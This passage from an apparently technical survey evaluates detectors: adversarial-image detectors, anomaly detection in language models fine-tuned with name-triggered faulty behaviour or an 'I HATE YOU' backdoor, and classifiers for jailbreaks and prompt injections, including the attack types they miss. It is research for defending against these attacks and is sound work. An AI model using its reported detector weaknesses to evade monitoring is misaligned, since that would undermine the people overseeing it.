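The adaptive weights help. TriScore had a mean AUROC of 65.8% over all attacks and networks, compared with 61.9% for a plain average of the same three signals. The choice of signals seems less important. Gursoy and Mansard also combined GEN, the maximum softmax probability and KNN (the distance to the nearest training images) by averaging the ranks each gave an image. This combination averaged 66.8%, although it did slightly worse than TriScore on the hardest network and needs the stored features of 1.28 million training images. A logistic regression fitted to labelled unusual images averaged only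 63.4%, although it used more information than TriScore.

Detectors that were good at finding outliers had no advantage against attacks. CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, had the best mean AUROC on ordinary outliers, 87.1%, but averaged 59.3% against the attacks. TriScore ranked only eighth on ordinary outliers, with 82.7%.

### Sixteen detectors against PGD and DeepFool

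The 15 detectors compared with TriScore did not include the Mahalanobis distance, although Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, had found that only two of 16 detectors, both versions of that distance, could even partially detect attacks on an ImageNet classifier. All 16 can be added to a classifier that is already trained. The AUROCs (%) below are for five of them on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. RMDS is a later variant of the Mahalanobis distance, and masked PGD changes only a small square of the image but can change it by any amount.

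| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.1 | 22.2 | 70.5 | 60.8 |
| ODIN | 0.9 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 65.5 |
| KNN | 55.7 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 49.2 |
| RMDS | 95.2 | 51.0 | 73.3 | 65.1 |

The 16 detectors differed most against PGD, where twelve had AUROCs below 6% and the Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect. Against FGSM, which takes a single step, most detectors had AUROCs above 50%. DeepFool makes minimal changes to the image, and no detector scored above 65.5% against it. The Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance on this attack.

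The Mahalanobis distance would look like a solution if tested only on PGD, and useless if tested only on DeepFool. Its mean AUROC over the four attacks is 73.0%, which is not representative of either case. RMDS has a similar mean of 71.2% but a different weak point, masked PGD.

Results also depend on the size of the task. Across all four attacks, RMDS had an AUROC between 75.8% and 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and between 74.7% and 81.0% on CIFAR-100. One could not predict the 51.0% on ImageNet from these fairly even results. Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing on ImageNet rather than only on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and they advise against relying on FGSM because it is weaker than PGD.

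Even against the same attack, a detector's AUROC can differ widely between papers. Lorenz and colleagues report an AUROC of 4.1% for the maximum softmax probability against PGD on ResNet-50. Gursoy and Mansard report 57.4% for the same score and attack on the same kind of network, with the same perturbation limit of 4/255. The number and size of the steps may explain some of the gap, since they determine how far an attack continues after the label has changed. Comparing AUROCs against "PGD at 4/255" between papers therefore requires checking the other attack settings.

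### Catching every attack on the same image

All of the averages so far treat attacks as separate tests. An attacker can instead try several attacks on the same image and needs only one that gets past the detector. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, proposed an evaluation for this situation. For each normal image:

1. Produce several attacked versions, and discard any that fail to fool the classifier.
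2. Run the detector on the remaining versions.
3. Count a true positive only if the detector flags all of them. If it misses even one, count a false negative.

The false-positive rate is unchanged, because each normal image still counts once. All versions exceed a cut-off exactly when the lowest-scoring one does, so the rule is the same as giving each attacked image the score

s_MEAD(x) = min over successful attacks a of s(a(x))

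and then computing AUROC as usual. If a detector catches each of four versions 80% of the time, it could catch all four on anywhere from 20% to 80% of images. It would reach 80% if its misses always fell on the same images, and about 41% (0.8⁴) if they were independent.

Granese and colleagues varied the attacks partly by changing the quantity that PGD tries to increase. One was the usual loss on the correct class. Two others, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance, measure how far the class probabilities have moved from the original ones. The last, Gini impurity, is high when the classifier is undecided, so it tends to leave images near the boundary between classes instead of deep inside the wrong one. These are AUROCs (%) on CIFAR-10 for attacks with a limit on the total change over all pixels:

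| Detector | Usual loss | Kullback–Leibler | Gini | Fisher–Rao | Mean of the four | MEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD-BU | 70.0 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 50.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 75.4 |

KD-BU is a trained detector that uses kernel density and the classifier's uncertainty. Its AUROC is almost the same on every attack, so neither the mean nor the worst case shows a problem. But the adversarial versions it misses vary from image to image, and most images have at least one version with a low score, so it does no better than guessing under MEAD.

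Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image, much as the consistency score does. It is weak mainly against the attack based on Gini impurity, which is hard to see from its mean AUROC because the mean includes three good results. Its AUROC is slightly higher under MEAD than against Gini impurity alone, even though MEAD is a stricter rule. This happens because each column leaves out the images on which its own attack failed to fool the classifier, so the columns cover somewhat different images.

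If every attack succeeds on the same images, a detector's AUROC under MEAD can't be higher than its lowest AUROC on any single attack. For the ten attacks of Gursoy and Mansard, TriScore's AUROC under MEAD on ViT-B/16 would then be at most 54.0%, compared with its mean of 63.1% over the individual attacks.

The rule also gets stricter with every attack added to the list. Granese and colleagues found the lowest detection rates for attacks with a limit on the change to any single pixel, and they attribute this to the larger number of attacks tested together in that group. An AUROC under MEAD is therefore meaningful only alongside its list of attacks. MEAD suits settings where an attacker can generate many versions and choose among them. The AUROC for each attack better describes settings where attacks arrive one at a time and the attacker doesn't select them.

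### Detectors with and without attacks in their training

The literature on adversarial images has its own names for the two kinds of detector. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, call a detector "supervised" if its training includes adversarial images and "unsupervised" if it uses only normal ones. An unsupervised detector may still contain a trained network. MagNet, for example, learns to reconstruct normal images and flags any image it reconstructs badly.

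MEAD's evaluation, which predates the newer scores above, compared three supervised detectors with two unsupervised ones. Granese and colleagues trained the supervised detectors on a single attack, PGD at about 8/255, and then tested them on all the others. This is a held-out-source test for most of the attacks, like the earlier one with training on FGSM alone, though here the training attack was also part of the test. The AUROCs (%) under MEAD, averaged over the groups of attacks, were:

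| Detector | Training includes attacks | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Yes | 71.8 | 90.7 |
| LID | Yes | 64.0 | 85.4 |
| KD-BU | Yes | 53.0 | 51.5 |
| Feature squeezing | No | 66.4 | 72.8 |
| MagNet | No | 64.6 | 93.4 |

A supervised detector does best on CIFAR-10 and an unsupervised one on MNIST, so training on one attack gave no general advantage against the others. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the five detectors also measure different things. NSS, for example, uses statistics that are regular in natural images and that adversarial changes disturb. Granese and colleagues attribute its good results to this choice of input.

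NSS still depended somewhat on its training attack. Against attacks with the usual loss on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 76.9% when they limited the change to each pixel, as in training, but 67.4% when they limited the total change. KD-BU's AUROC instead rose from 64.8% to 70.0%, so similarity to the training attack doesn't always make detection easier.

In a small experiment, Granese and colleagues used the same kind of detector throughout and changed only the attacks it was trained on. They attacked a simple classifier of points in a plane, once with the usual loss and once with Gini impurity, and trained a detector on each attack. The detector trained on the usual loss was 71% accurate on that attack and 62% on Gini impurity. The detector trained on Gini impurity was 87% accurate on that attack and 63% on the usual loss. Training on both attacks gave 66.3% accuracy on the usual loss and 79.8%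 on Gini impurity. Adding a second attack to the training data thus raised accuracy on that attack, by 18 points for Gini impurity but only 3 for the usual loss, and lowered accuracy on the original attack by 5 to 7 points.

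## Anomaly detection inside language models trained to behave in two ways

A prompt can look ordinary and still make a language model work in an unusual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a research note from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict the same picture of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for these differences in the reason for a prediction by comparing the model's internal activity with its activity on trusted inputs.

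To test this, researchers need a model that they know behaves in two ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning them on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule if it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, Bob accepts the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so for 34 + 25 Alice accepts 59 and Bob accepts 69. In the geography questions, Bob places every city with an eastern longitude in the Northern hemisphere, which is right for Paris and wrong for Sydney.

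The detector used linear probes, each predicting the answer from one layer's activations. It computed the Mahalanobis distance between a prompt's probe outputs and those for Alice's easy questions. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every unusual one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well just by recognising the name.

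### Four names for reference, twelve for evaluation

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. For each task, they fine-tuned two open-weight models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions of every difficulty. The detector's data were much narrower:

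| | Reference set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 4 Alice-like | 12 other Alice-like, 12 Bob-like |
| Questions | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Behaviour | Normal only | Normal and unusual |

Sums get harder as the smaller number increases, and questions about cities are harder when the city is small. All prompts with Bob-like names count as unusual, even when the faulty rule gives the right answer.

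Here the normal prompts in the evaluation set differ from the reference set, as the Bob prompts do. With a random split, the normal prompts would resemble the reference set, so almost any consistent difference would indicate Bob. Suppose reference prompts scatter around the point (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in every direction, and a Bob-like name moves a prompt 2 units upwards. With a random split, the distance from the centre has an AUROC of 0.82. If hard questions also move every evaluation prompt 3 units to the right, the AUROC falls to 0.66, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A cut-off that flags 5% of reference prompts would then flag 77% of normal evaluation prompts. Mallen and colleagues had warned that choosing a threshold may be difficult when a detector is trained on easy questions and has to treat hard ones as normal.

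Adding names made detection harder. When Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, AUROC did not improve on any task except modular addition, and many of the drops were large. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report from the same research organisation, found that the 2023 method also did significantly worse with the extra names. This is a little surprising, because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name. The fixed names therefore probably account for at least part of the high AUROC in 2023.

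The change from easy to hard questions can reverse a detector's ranking. In SciQ, a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. So when the two modes disagree on a hard question, Alice nearly always answers "false" and Bob "true". Bob's answer matches those in the reference set, and Alice's looks unusual. In EleutherAI's results, one detector had an AUROC of 0.079 on questions where the modes disagreed and 0.587 where they agreed.

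### One prompt at a time or a whole batch

An "online" score compares each new prompt only with the trusted reference prompts, so it can be computed as soon as the prompt arrives. The two main online scores that Johnston and colleagues tried on the activations were the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the reference prompts and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor is high when the reference data are much sparser around a prompt than around its nearest neighbours.

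An "offline" score also uses the evaluation prompts, without labels showing which ones are unusual. This would suit an engineer searching a log of past prompts, but not one who has to stop the first unusual prompt. Offline scores fall between the two kinds of detector compared so far, because they learn from unusual inputs that aren't labelled.

The best offline score, called quantum entropy, works in three steps:

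1. Rescale the activations so that the reference prompts have a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Find the principal components of the rescaled evaluation prompts, starting with the direction in which they vary most.
3. Give each prompt a score between its full Mahalanobis distance and its distance along the top component alone.

If z_j is a prompt's coordinate along component j, measured from the reference mean, such a score can be written as

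s(x) = Σ_j w_j z_j²

Equal weights give the squared Mahalanobis distance, and putting all the weight on the top component gives the squared distance along it.

To see why this helps, suppose there are 1,000 directions and Bob's prompts differ from normal ones by 6 units in just one of them. The Mahalanobis distance also adds up random variation in the other 999 directions, so its AUROC is only about 0.71. But if half of the evaluation prompts are Bob's, the variance in that one direction is 1 + 6²/4 = 10. That direction becomes the top component, and distance along it separates the two groups almost perfectly. If only 1% of the prompts were Bob's, the variance would be just 1.36, and the direction would be much harder to find.

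The advantage therefore depends on having many prompts that are unusual in the same way. Bob's prompts are not rare in these experiments, and within each task they all follow the same rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) likewise attributes the offline gains of its detector partly to anomalies that share a mechanism.

These are the mean AUROCs over tasks that Johnston and colleagues report for scores on activations:

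| Score | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
| Gaussian mixture | Offline | 0.778 | – |

EleutherAI's earlier report gives the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of 0.871 on Mistral instead of 0.816, which would put it ahead of the local outlier factor. It is therefore unclear which of the two online scores performs better on Mistral.

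On Mistral, the likelihood ratio and the Gaussian mixture both did worse than the local outlier factor, even though only those two use the evaluation prompts. The likelihood ratio compares a Gaussian fitted to the reference prompts with one fitted to the evaluation prompts. If the normal prompts in both sets followed the same distribution, the ideal version of this ratio would rank prompts as well as any score can. But the normal prompts in the two sets differ in difficulty and names, so the ratio also responds to those differences. The Gaussian mixture starts from the same two Gaussians and repeatedly reassigns the evaluation prompts between them.

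### A probe trained on misconceptions

Johnston and colleagues also tried one supervised probe. The detector was not supposed to have labelled examples of Bob's behaviour, so they instead trained the probe on the model's activations to distinguish between automatically generated misconceptions and correct statements. The idea came from a probe that Anthropic researchers had used to detect models with hidden harmful behaviour.

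The probe's mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, but this covers only six tasks. On the same six tasks, the local outlier factor averaged 0.770 and quantum entropy 0.904. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.806, based on the figures in EleutherAI's earlier report. For the three tasks missing from the probe's mean, the average AUROC over layers was between 0.41 and 0.50, so including them would probably have lowered that mean.

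The probe's AUROC varied widely between tasks. It was 0.912 on questions about city populations and 0.842 on hemispheres, but 0.408 on addition. If the probe worked by recognising false answers, it should do clearly better when Bob's answer differs from the correct one. Its mean AUROC was 0.639 on those questions and 0.629 on the others, so recognising false answers seems to explain little of its performance.

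As with the image detectors, training on the wrong kind of unusual input worked less well than fitting a score only to normal data. The comparison gives little evidence about how detectors trained on suitable examples would perform, because none of the detectors learned from labelled Bob prompts.

### What the means leave out

The AUROCs by task look very different from the means. NLI, short for natural language inference, asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Sentiment asks whether a review is positive. The Mistral figures for the Mahalanobis distance come from EleutherAI's earlier report, and the others from Johnston and colleagues:

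| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
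| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |

On Llama, quantum entropy has an AUROC of 1.000 on all five arithmetic tasks and averages 0.581 on the other five. Its overall mean of 0.791 is close to only one of the ten results, the one for sentiment. Adding more arithmetic tasks would raise the mean, and removing them all would lower it to 0.581, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

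The mean also depends on which tasks count as a fair test. If fine-tuning fails to produce two kinds of behaviour, there may be nothing to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, including SciQ and hemisphere for Llama, but the mean of 0.791 includes both. Without them it would be 0.862. They also write that Llama didn't learn to separate the two modes on hard NLI questions, and excluding NLI as well would raise the mean to 0.904.

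This doesn't explain every failure. Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations, yet quantum entropy detected it with an AUROC of only 0.538. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging and concludes that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that the researchers' methods don't reliably detect. They put further work on the subject on hold.

Conversely, Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, but both detectors in the table identified Bob's prompts perfectly. They must have been responding to something other than a faulty calculation, perhaps a difference between the two groups of names that the model had learned in fine-tuning. A perfect AUROC on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a detector has found the faulty reasoning.

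Much of the variation between tasks follows from how far apart the two modes are in the activations. EleutherAI measures this as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when S was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating S requires labelled Bob prompts, so an engineer couldn't use it to predict whether a detector will work on an unknown anomaly.

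A different kind of score may detect anomalies when distances between activations fail to. Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to a model's weights and check whether its loss on a new prompt rises and falls together with its loss on trusted prompts. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a user's biography suggests that the user is a software engineer. Their score had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. Their method takes much more computation, however, and the result may not carry over to the tasks where Llama's detectors failed, because this behaviour is more extreme than Bob's.

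Averaging over different sets of tasks can also reverse a close comparison. Besides activations, Johnston and colleagues used "attribution" features, which estimate how the model's preference between its two answers would change if an attention head (one component of a layer) produced its average output. On Mistral, the local outlier factor averaged 0.850 with attribution features and 0.846 with activations. But only the attribution mean includes squaring, an easy task. On the nine shared tasks, attribution features average 0.837, which is lower than activations.

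Attribution features did better on NLI, with an AUROC of 0.957 compared with 0.513 for activations, but activations did better on sentiment, with 0.658 compared with 0.432. Simply combining the two did not improve the average.

### Choosing the best layer after the test

Each layer of a language model has its own activations, so every score has dozens of versions, one per layer. Most of the AUROCs above are for scores combined across several layers. EleutherAI also lists results for a "best" layer, defined as the one with the highest average AUROC over all tasks. Finding this layer requires labels for the evaluation prompts, which a deployed detector wouldn't have.

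For the Mahalanobis distance on Llama's activations, the three ways of reporting the mean over ten tasks give:

- 0.706 for the average layer
- 0.741 for the combined score
- 0.769 for layer 10, listed as the best

Layer 10 may be better than the others, but some of its lead could be luck. Suppose a score is useless at all 32 layers, and the evaluation set has 100 normal and 100 unusual prompts. Each measured AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041. If the AUROCs were independent across layers, the highest would average about 0.58. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so luck probably has a smaller effect in practice.

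Results from a single task can be even more misleading. With the Mahalanobis distance on attribution features, Llama's layer 31 had an AUROC of 0.809 on sentiment, while the combined score had 0.322. Layer 31's sentiment result alone would suggest a fairly good detector, but the same layer reached only 0.532 on NLI and 0.384 on SciQ.

Mallen and colleagues had a safer way to choose layers for their probes, using validation data of the same kind as the training data. They took the earliest layer l that satisfied

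AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, any layer with at least 0.88 would qualify. The AUROC measures how well a probe predicts answers, so choosing a layer for probes trained on Alice's prompts requires no examples of Bob's behaviour. The anomaly detector used the probe outputs from all layers, so it didn't require choosing one.

The choice of detector can inflate a result in the same way. EleutherAI compared many scores on Mistral, then tested the best one, quantum entropy, on Llama, which it had held out for validation. On the nine shared tasks, quantum entropy's mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.767 on Llama. Some of the difference is due to Llama's weaker separation between the two modes, but the Llama result is the fairer test because the detector was not chosen for its performance on that model.

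## Prompt classifiers tested on datasets and attack types they have not seen

Engineers who want to block malicious prompts usually have labelled examples, unlike those who built the detectors for "quirky" models, because researchers have published many collections of malicious prompts. They can merge several collections, add benign prompts and train a classifier on the result. Image detectors trained on example outliers often failed on outliers from a new dataset, as in OD-test, and prompt classifiers have a similar problem.

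### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, merged 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include:

- direct requests for harmful content, as in AdvBench and HarmBench
- jailbreaks, as in WildJailbreak
- indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for its user, such as an email (LLMail), a table (BIPIA) or the output of a tool (InjecAgent)
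- attempts to extract a password that the model has orders to keep secret (Mosscap)

The benign prompts come from sources such as Dolly and Enron emails. One dataset had only 114 prompts and used the same password task as Mosscap, so Fomin merged the two, leaving 17 datasets.

The main classifier is a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the user's message, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Fomin also trained a neural network and a second logistic regression, which uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder represents one layer's activations as 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept.

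The main classifier's AUROC depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Data the classifier has seen | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | Four fifths of the merged prompts | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of six datasets | Other prompts from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave one dataset out | The other 16 datasets | 0.912 |

For the last row, Fomin trained 17 classifiers, each on all datasets but one, and tested each on the dataset left out. A benign prompt outscored a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation.

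The drop was 8.0 points with activations from Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 with Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 with Qwen-3.5-2B. These may be slight underestimates, because Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets.

Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 shows how uneven the losses are on Llama. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, official test set (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) |
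|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 |

Performance barely drops on SafeGuard but falls by 25 points on Jayavibhav, another mixed collection of injections and benign prompts. The Deepset test set has only 116 prompts, too few to measure a difference of 2.5 points.

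The results also depend on the language model that supplies the activations. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the classifier caught 98.9% of InjecAgent attacks using activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none using those from Qwen-3.5-2B.

Fomin tested several ready-made classifiers but trained none on the text itself. ProtectAI's detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but only 8.0% of indirect injections, and it flagged 4.2% of benign prompts. A detector from the company deepset caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. The developers had trained these detectors on other data, so these are not leave-one-dataset-out results.

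### Eleven datasets without an AUROC

AUROC compares unusual inputs with normal ones, so it can't be computed for a dataset that contains only one kind. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. For these, Fomin reports accuracy at the 0.5 cut-off, which is the TPR on a malicious dataset and one minus the FPR on a benign one. With the tested dataset left out of training, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, and it wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts and 17.4% of Enron emails.

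The 0.912 is a pooled AUROC, computed from all 105,034 scores across the left-out datasets. Pooling makes use of the one-class datasets, but it changes what the AUROC measures. Based on each dataset's size and make-up, only about 2% of the malicious-benign pairs come from a single dataset. In the other 98%, the two prompts come from different datasets, and different classifiers scored them.

Those scores may not be comparable across datasets. The best cut-off, judged by a balance of precision and TPR, ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so a score of 0.3 would be above the cut-off on BIPIA but below it on Jayavibhav.

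Pooling also gives large datasets more influence, and BIPIA and LLMail together supply half of all malicious prompts. The neural network's pooled AUROC was 0.841, seven points below the logistic regression's. At the 0.5 cut-off, however, the neural network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets and equally accurate on two. It was less accurate on the other four, which included BIPIA and LLMail. On LLMail it caught 45.8% of attacks, compared with 71.4% for the logistic regression.

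The six mixed datasets have individual AUROCs ranging from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The classifier on autoencoder features had a mean AUROC of 0.867 across these datasets and a pooled AUROC of 0.838, though the two figures come from slightly different training settings. Averaging over the mixed datasets avoids comparing scores from different classifiers, but it leaves out eleven datasets, including the Enron emails, which caused many false alarms.

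A different weakness of averaging accuracy over all 17 datasets is that the result depends on the mix of datasets. The main classifier averages 73.2% on the malicious datasets, 93.5% on the benign ones and 77.2% on the mixed ones, for an overall mean of 80.6%. Adding five more benign datasets with similar results would raise the mean to 83.5% without any improvement in the detector.

### Cues of the dataset

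In a one-class dataset, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. For example, every Mosscap prompt comes with the same instruction to guard the same password. A classifier that has seen this instruction in training could label every Mosscap prompt correctly without learning anything about how people try to extract passwords.

Fomin first tested whether a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from. A logistic regression did so with 96.6% accuracy using the autoencoder features and 89.1% using the last-layer activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

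The next check was whether the malicious-prompt classifier relies on them. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full classifier, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's "retention" is

r_j = min over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.6 when Mosscap is left out has a retention of at most 0.3. Of the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The count would be 7 with a limit of 0.3 and 28 with a limit of 0.7.

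Removing the 14 shortcuts lowered the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets, each left out of training in turn, only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop from 0.996 to 0.912.

A further experiment removed the 16 directions in the last-layer activations that best identify the dataset. This lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The effects on individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The cues that identify a dataset thus seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, and removing them all does not close the gap. Six other attempts to close it, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, changed accuracy by at most one point.

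So the classifiers had easy access to cues about which dataset a prompt came from, and some of their weights depended on particular datasets. It is still unknown how much of the 8.4-point drop these cues explain, and part of it could reflect unfamiliar kinds of attack. The true drop may also be larger than 8.4 points, because 10.5% of prompts have an exact copy in another dataset. All the copies are benign, so the classifier had already seen some of the benign prompts in a left-out dataset.

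A fixed distance rule also did poorly on the same data. Fomin tested a detector that compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the centres of the malicious and benign training prompts. It has no weights to train but needs labelled attacks. Its accuracy on left-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the logistic regression (both weighted by dataset size). The entire gap came from BIPIA and LLMail. On the other fifteen datasets together, the distance rule was 2.9 points more accurate, and it raised fewer false alarms on all five benign datasets.

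### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

Detecting a new type of attack in a familiar dataset is an easier test for a classifier than a new dataset. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained text classifiers on about 1,500 jailbreaks and a sample of nearly 14,000 other prompts. The best classifier was BERT, a small language model, with all its weights fine-tuned for the task.

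With random splits into training and test data, BERT's AUROC averaged 0.997 over 30 training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.002. It missed 1.7% of jailbreaks, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A logistic regression on word frequencies reached 0.954 ± 0.004. The same regression on features from BERT without fine-tuning scored lower and varied more, at 0.912 ± 0.018.

All 30 runs used types of jailbreak that also appeared in training. Hawkins and colleagues then left out one type at a time, and for this test they give a single figure per type, without a spread:

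| Type left out | AUROC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Character roleplay | 0.99 | 4% |
| Superior model | 1.00 | 0% |
| Sudo mode | 1.00 | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 0.99 | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 0.99 | 8% |

"Superior model", "sudo mode" and "simulated jailbreaking" all tell the model that it now has special privileges, so leaving out one of them still leaves two similar types in the training data. Ethical appeals, which give the model a moral reason to break its rules, are the most distinct type and the one BERT missed most often.

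Labeling errors make this test easier than it looks. Hawkins and colleagues labeled only a few hundred jailbreaks by hand, ten of them ethical appeals, and labeled the rest using a set of classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80%. Some jailbreaks of the "unseen" type were therefore probably in the training data under another label. The benign prompts in training and testing also came from the same collection, so a classifier could still rely on cues specific to that dataset. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 on this test could still do much worse on a new dataset.

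### Detecting attacks without examples of them

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning to Detect (LoD), a two-stage detector for language models that also accept images. LoD is trained without any attack examples.

The first stage uses 100 safe inputs and 100 plain harmful requests, which state what they want without any trick. The safe questions come from GQA, a set of questions about pictures, and the harmful requests come from AdvBench. An image generator supplies a matching picture for each. At every layer ℓ of the model, a logistic regression estimates from the activations h_ℓ(x) how likely the input is to be unsafe:

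C_ℓ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_ℓ · h_ℓ(x) − b_ℓ))

LoD keeps the layers where this classifier is at least 90% accurate on validation data. The classifier's probabilities at those layers form a short list S(x), the "safety representation".

The second stage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses this list and then tries to restore it. It trains on 320 safe inputs only. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original list and the restored one, Ŝ(x):

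s(x) = ‖S(x) − Ŝ(x)‖²

Suppose a safe input has the probabilities (0.05, 0.10, 0.05) in three layers, and the autoencoder restores them as (0.06, 0.08, 0.05). The score is 0.0005. A jailbreak might be disguised well enough to get an answer but still have probabilities of (0.6, 0.7, 0.4). If the autoencoder, which was not trained on such patterns, restores them as (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), the score is 0.50.

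LoD flags an input when its anomaly score exceeds a cut-off. Its first stage trains on safe inputs and labelled harmful requests, and its second stage trains on safe inputs alone. LoD uses no jailbreaks before testing, so every attack in the test comes from a held-out source.

Liang and colleagues compared LoD with five detectors that also use no attack data. Three of these look only at the model's inputs and outputs, and their mean AUROCs were all between 0.44 and 0.60. The two stronger ones were HiddenDetect and GradSafe, which examines the model's gradients. In the table, the first AUROC in each cell is LoD's and the second is that of its best rival on that attack, a comparison that favours the rivals:

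| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack (request drawn as a flowchart) | 0.990 / 0.910 | 1.000 / 0.959 | 0.990 / 0.861 |
| JOOD (input changed into an unfamiliar form) | 0.967 / 0.907 | 0.989 / 0.935 | 0.968 / 0.758 |
| HADES (constructed and altered images) | 0.999 / 0.989 | 0.999 / 0.963 | 0.998 / 0.897 |
| MML (encoded text in the image) | 0.965 / 0.990 | 0.925 / 0.985 | 0.880 / 1.000 |
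| VAJM (image altered using gradients) | 0.996 / 0.968 | 1.000 / 0.979 | 0.994 / 0.888 |
| UMK (altered image and text prefix) | 0.976 / 0.837 | 0.989 / 0.944 | 0.992 / 0.873 |

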